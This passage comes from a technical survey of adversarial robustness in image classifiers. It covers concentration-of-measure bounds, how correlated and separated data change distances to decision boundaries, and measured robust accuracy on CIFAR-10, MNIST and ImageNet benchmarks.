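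For example, suppose a class consists of all images that differ from one photograph of this size in at most 10,000 channels. This class is a ball around the photograph, and in high dimensions almost all of a ball lies at its surface. At 8 bits, about 3,600 times as many images differ from the photograph in exactly 10,000 channels as in exactly 9,999. The photograph itself needs 10,001 channel changes to leave the class, but all but about one in 3,600 members can leave after a single change, far fewer than the theorem allows.

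The same construction works for a collection of photographs, as long as any two of them differ in more than 20,000 channels. A classifier can give each photograph's label to every image within 10,000 changes of that photograph, and leave all other images unlabelled. An adversary then needs more than 10,000 changes to alter the label of any photograph in the collection, about 30 times the universal limit of 325 for the median image in a class.

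## Real images and trained classifiers, 2019 to 2026

How far a trained network's boundary lies from photographs depends on the photographs and on the training, and theorems about static determine neither.

### How the assumptions fail

The inequality P(R(x) ≤ r) ≤ Q(f(x), Lr) holds for inputs with any distribution. We needed independence only to bound Q. For real data, the bound therefore depends on how spread out the score f(x) is, which can vary greatly with the direction of the weights.

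If pixels are independent and have equal variances, the score of a linear classifier with ‖w‖₂ = 1 has the same variance as each pixel, whatever w is. But neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. A crude model of this has 10,000 jointly normal pixels, each with a standard deviation of 0.29 (the value for brightness uniform on [0, 1]), and a correlation of 1/2 between every pair. The score then has a standard deviation of 20.4 if the weights are equal, but only 0.20 if they add up to zero. With the threshold at the mean score, the average distance to the boundary is 16.3 for equal weights and 0.16 for weights that add up to zero, compared with 0.23 for both if the pixels were independent.

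Real classes also occupy separate regions, which can leave very few inputs near the boundary. Suppose that each of an input's 10,000 coordinates is 0.1y + z, where y is the true label, +1 or −1, and the z's are independent standard normal variables. Each coordinate is almost standard normal, and any two have a correlation of only about 0.01. But a linear classifier that gives every coordinate a weight of 0.01 has the score 10y + Z, where Z is standard normal. A typical input is therefore about 10 away from the boundary, and fewer than one in 10^18 lies within 1 of it. If the coordinates were independent standard normal variables, the average distance would be 0.80, and 68% of inputs would lie within 1.

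The same data can also lie much nearer to a boundary than independent inputs would. If the first coordinate is instead 0.05y + 0.01z, it varies very little but still predicts the label. A classifier that uses only this coordinate mislabels about 3 inputs in 10 million, and its boundary is typically 0.05 from an input.

Training for accuracy favours such directions. For two normal classes with the same spread, the most accurate weights are proportional to the difference between the class means divided by the variance. Here that gives 500 for the first coordinate and 0.1 for each of the others, and the typical distance is 0.25. Ignoring the first coordinate would make the classifier 40 times as robust but raise its error rate to about 10^(−23). A bound that holds for all weights still holds after the weights are fitted to the data, but here no useful bound holds for all of them, so the choice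 of direction matters.

### Measuring how images concentrate

The upper limits of 2018 depend on how fast an error region grows when we add all inputs within a given distance. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, estimated this growth for real image collections. For an error rate α and a distance ε, they searched for a set that contains at least a share α of the images and has the fewest images within ε of it. The smallest possible share of images within ε of such a set is a lower limit on the adversary's success rate against every classifier with an error rate of at least α.

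Searching all sets is impossible, and little can be learned about complicated ones from a finite sample, so the researchers used simple shapes. For the ∞-norm, the candidate error region was everything outside T rectangular boxes, and for the 2-norm it was a union of T balls. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as T grows, provided there are at least T⁴ sample images. When they tried sets defined by neural networks, the results on the sample did not hold for new images.

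Their algorithm places the boxes around dense clusters of images, so the error region is everything outside them and stays away from most images. For CIFAR-10, they found a region that holds 5.94% of the test images and grows to 18.13% when each channel can change by up to 8/255. They compared such regions with a network that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained on perturbed images, a method called *adversarial training*. That network mislabelled 12.7% of unperturbed images and 52.96% under attack, while a region of about the same initial size grew to only 29.21%. The gap was much smaller on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. At a radius of 0.3, the network mislabelled 10.70% of images under attack and the region grew to 8.28%.

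In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) found many slower-growing regions. The set of points within ε of a half-space is another half-space, whose boundary follows from the dual-norm formula, so the growth is the probability that w·x falls in an interval of length ε‖w‖_q next to the threshold. To keep this probability small, their algorithm looks for weights with a small ‖w‖_q and a large variance of w·x. It starts from the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them.

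They first tested both methods on 30,000 normal vectors with 784 independent coordinates, where theory gives the exact answer. A set holding half the probability must hold at least 84.13% after it is expanded by an ∞-norm distance of 1. The half-space method gave 84.18%, while every region the boxes produced grew to include everything. The difference was also large on images.

| Images | ∞-norm radius | Growth with boxes | Growth with half-spaces |
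|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 1.15% to 7.24% | 1.25% to 1.75% |
| Fashion-MNIST, grey images of clothing | 0.3 | 6.13% to 17.46% | 5.24% to 8.01% |
| SVHN, photographs of house numbers | 0.01 | 8.83% to 10.17% | 5.23% to 5.56% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 5.94% to 18.13% | 5.22% to 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 5.28% to 28.83% | 5.19% to 7.34% |

Prescott and co-authors chose each half-space using half of the images and measured its growth on the other half, so these figures don't depend on a convergence theorem. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, concentration of measure allows a classifier that is right on nearly 94% of images under attack. But the estimate ignores the labels, because this classifier is defined as correct everywhere outside the half-space. The method also gives no way to train it.

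Prescott and colleagues also extended the Gaussian isoperimetric theorem to correlated coordinates. For distances in the 2-norm, their version replaces η in Φ(a + η) with η divided by the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variance. In the example with correlated pixels, this standard deviation is 20.4, so a classifier that assigns half of the images to each class can have an average distance to its decision boundary of at most 16.3. The classifier with equal weights reaches this limit.

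### The same pictures with different pixel values

An invertible change to the pixel values may alter every distance, but it leaves the best possible accuracy unchanged, because a classifier can undo the change first. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, give an example with uniformly random images. If the label depends on whether one fixed pixel is brighter than 1/2, a share 2ε of the images lies within ε of the boundary in the ∞-norm, which is 6% at ε = 8/255. If the label depends on whether the sum of all n channel values exceeds n/2, the share is at least 1 − 1/(4nε²), which is 92% at the same ε for n = 3,072, the number of channel values in a CIFAR-10 image. An invertible map turns one problem into the other, and both have a perfect classifier.

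Their experiments increased the contrast of CIFAR-10 photographs by pushing each channel value towards 0 or 1. At one strong setting, 0.6 becomes 0.91 and 0.4 becomes 0.09, but the objects remain recognizable. Adversarially trained networks had a robust accuracy at 8/255 of 43.2% when trained and tested on the original photographs, and 79.7% at this setting. Their accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 85.4% to 80.0%, while networks with ordinary training kept almost all of theirs.

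Digits showed the same sensitivity. When every pixel was rounded to black or white, a network's robust error was proven to be at most 3.0%, compared with 37.7% for the same method on the original digits. The rounded digits are easy to protect because a classifier can begin by rounding each pixel again, which removes any perturbation with an ∞-norm below 1/2. In terms of anti-concentration, no pixel value in the rounded digits is near the rounding threshold of 1/2.

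Greater contrast also increases the distance between classes, but this can't fully explain the gain in robustness. Ding and co-authors rescaled the original digits and the black-and-white ones so that the distance between classes matched that of a blurred version. Robust accuracy was still 91.3% for the blurred digits, 94.6% for the rescaled originals and 98.6% for the rescaled black-and-white ones. Harder tasks don't always give less robust networks, either. Reducing Fashion-MNIST images to outlines lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.7% to 88.3% but raised robust accuracy from 65.3% to 86.6%.

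### Robustness requires small volume

How special must a distribution be for a robust classifier to exist? Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, answer in terms of volume. Their inputs lie in the n-dimensional unit ball, and the adversary can make any change of 2-norm up to ε. If a classifier gives the correct label despite every such change on all but a share δ of inputs, then for some class, at least a share 1 − δ of its inputs lies in a set S with

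Vol(S) ≤ e^(−nε)·Vol(A),

where A is the region to which the classifier gives that class's label.

To prove this, choose a class on which the classifier fails for at most a share δ of inputs, and let S be the set of points whose surrounding ball of radius ε lies entirely in A. Adding a ball of radius ε to S gives a set that still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, the n-th root of the volume of such a sum is at least the sum of the two n-th roots. For the added ball, this root is ε times that of the unit ball, and hence at least ε times that of A. So

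Vol(S)^(1/n) ≤ (1 − ε)·Vol(A)^(1/n),

and taking n-th powers gives the result because 1 − ε ≤ e^(−ε). With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the factor e^(−nε) is about 5 × 10^(−14).

This condition is weaker for digital images than it looks. The cube of all possible CIFAR-10 images fits into a ball of radius 27.7 but fills only about 10^(−966) of its volume. A perturbation of length 0.5 corresponds to ε = 0.018 after scaling, which makes the factor about 10^(−24). So even uniformly random images satisfy the condition if A fills a reasonable share of the ball. The theorem is informative only when A is very small.

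Two classes could occupy the same small set, so small volume alone isn't enough for robustness. Pal and co-authors therefore also require each class to have its own set that contains all but a share δ of its inputs, with at most a share γ of any class lying within 2ε of the other classes' sets. A classifier can then label everything within ε of a class's set as that class, except where these regions overlap, and fail on at most a share δ + γ of inputs.

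A classifier can be robust even when the sets that the two classes occupy intersect. Suppose all coordinates lie between −1 and 1, one class fills the slab where |x₁| ≤ 0.01, and the other fills the slab where |x₂| ≤ 0.01. In any dimension, some classifier fails on at most 5% of inputs under perturbations of size up to ε = 0.02. The 2018 limits for spread-out classes don't rule this out, because they weaken as the density within a class rises.

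### Stable under noise but easy to attack

A classifier can have well-separated classes and still be fragile relative to the size of its inputs. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) models this with two classes, each spread uniformly over a unit ball, with centres 2ε apart and a flat boundary midway between them. In n = 10,000 dimensions with ε = 0.05, the balls overlap heavily, yet the classifier mislabels fewer than 2 inputs in a million. Almost every input lies between 0.02 and 0.08 from the boundary. Random noise of length 0.5, ten times the typical distance to the boundary, causes an error with probability at most 0.4%.

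Here each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.01 within a class, so the typical distance is five standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.80 for independent normal inputs. But the distance is only 5% of the input's length. Sutton and co-authors also study a model in which the typical distance shrinks to zero as n grows. In that model, random noise changes a fixed share of labels whatever the dimension, so noise tests do reveal the fragility.

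They prove a general bound on noise tests as well. Suppose a flat boundary lies at distance r from x, and we draw a random point from the ball of radius D around x, where D ≥ r. The points of this ball beyond the boundary fit into half a ball of radius √(D² − r²), so the random point is among them with probability at most

½(1 − r²/D²)^(n/2).

For n = 3,072 and D = 10r, this is about 1 in 10 million.

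To test real networks, they trained a separate classifier for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. In the median pair, a gradient-based attack succeeded on 90% of test images. They then applied 2,000 random perturbations to each of these images. Perturbations up to five times as long as the successful attack changed the label at least once for 2.6% of the images, and those up to ten times as long did so for 41%. For ResNet50, a standard network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, the attack succeeded on 94.2% of images, and random perturbations up to ten times as long changed the label for only 2.5% of those.

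If the CIFAR-10 boundaries were flat, noise would have to be about 16 times as long as the smallest perturbation to change 41% of labels within 2,000 attempts. Either the boundaries bend towards the images at these distances, or the attack often missed a shorter perturbation. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) restricts the random directions to subspaces spanned by adversarial perturbations. The distance to the boundary grows with the dimension of the subspace, but less than proportionally. This would also happen with a flat boundary, because the typical distance to it would grow no faster than the square root of the dimension.

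Adding noise during training did little against attacks in Sutton and co-authors' experiments and greatly reduced accuracy.

### Robust accuracy in 2026

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust networks from the public ranking RobustBench with ordinarily trained networks. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. The table lists the most robust network for each benchmark. For comparison, its last column gives the average distance from a uniformly random image to the boundary of a linear classifier that sums all channel values and uses the mean sum as its threshold.

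| Photographs | Norm and radius | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Average distance for random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ∞-norm, 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 0.0042 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2-norm, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | ∞-norm, 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 0.0042 |
| ImageNet | ∞-norm, 4/255 ≈ 0.016 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 0.0006 |

All four networks come from *MeanSparse* (2024), which makes the internal features of an already trained network sparser. No network in the ranking is newer than 2024, so better ones may exist. The figures are upper estimates, because a stronger attack could find more errors. For example, *MeanSparse* reports 78.21% under a single attack with 50 gradient steps for the CIFAR-10 network that scores 75.28% under AutoAttack.

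The radii are all larger than the corresponding distances for random images, by a factor of about two in the 2-norm and between 7 and 27 in the ∞-norm. The ∞-norm comparison exaggerates the networks' advantage, because adding up all the channels is an especially fragile rule in that norm. A classifier that thresholds a single channel at 1/2 has an average distance of 0.25 on random images.

Ding and colleagues show that if a classifier assigns ten labels equally often to uniformly random images, at least 94% of those images lie within 0.5 in the 2-norm of an image with a different label. At most 6% can therefore be robust at that radius, regardless of the number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, which also has ten equally common classes, the best network withstands AutoAttack at the same radius on 87% of test photographs. Robust training clearly benefits from the way photographs differ from random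 images.

The measured concentration of CIFAR-10 would allow networks to be much more robust. At 8/255, the best network misclassifies 24.7% of test images under attack and 6.4% without an attack, whereas expanding the half-space that contains 5.22% of the images by the same radius raises its share to only 6.28%. Robustness also comes with lower accuracy on unperturbed images. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, about 6 and 12 percentage points more than the most robust networks at the ∞-norm radii.

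Networks without robust training have boundaries much closer to photographs. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) reports an average 2-norm distance of 0.27 from natural images to the nearest boundary, estimated with an attack called DeepFool. If the channel values run from 0 to 1, this is close to the distance of 0.23 for random images and a linear classifier. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the two distances depend on different mechanisms.

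### Noise images and photographs

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison of R(x) for noise images and photographs on the same trained network. It measures the distance to the region that a network associates with the class "truck", starting from either uniformly random images or photographs of other things. Across the networks tested, the two distances were strongly correlated, and photographs were consistently slightly closer to the region. But in De Palma and co-authors' experiments with black-and-white digits, real images were farther from the boundary than random ones.

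The distance to one chosen class is only an upper bound on R(x), because a much smaller change might produce some other label. No published measurement from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare noise and photographs by their distance to the nearest boundary. The available results therefore don't show whether the slight difference for trucks also holds for the smallest perturbation that changes the label.
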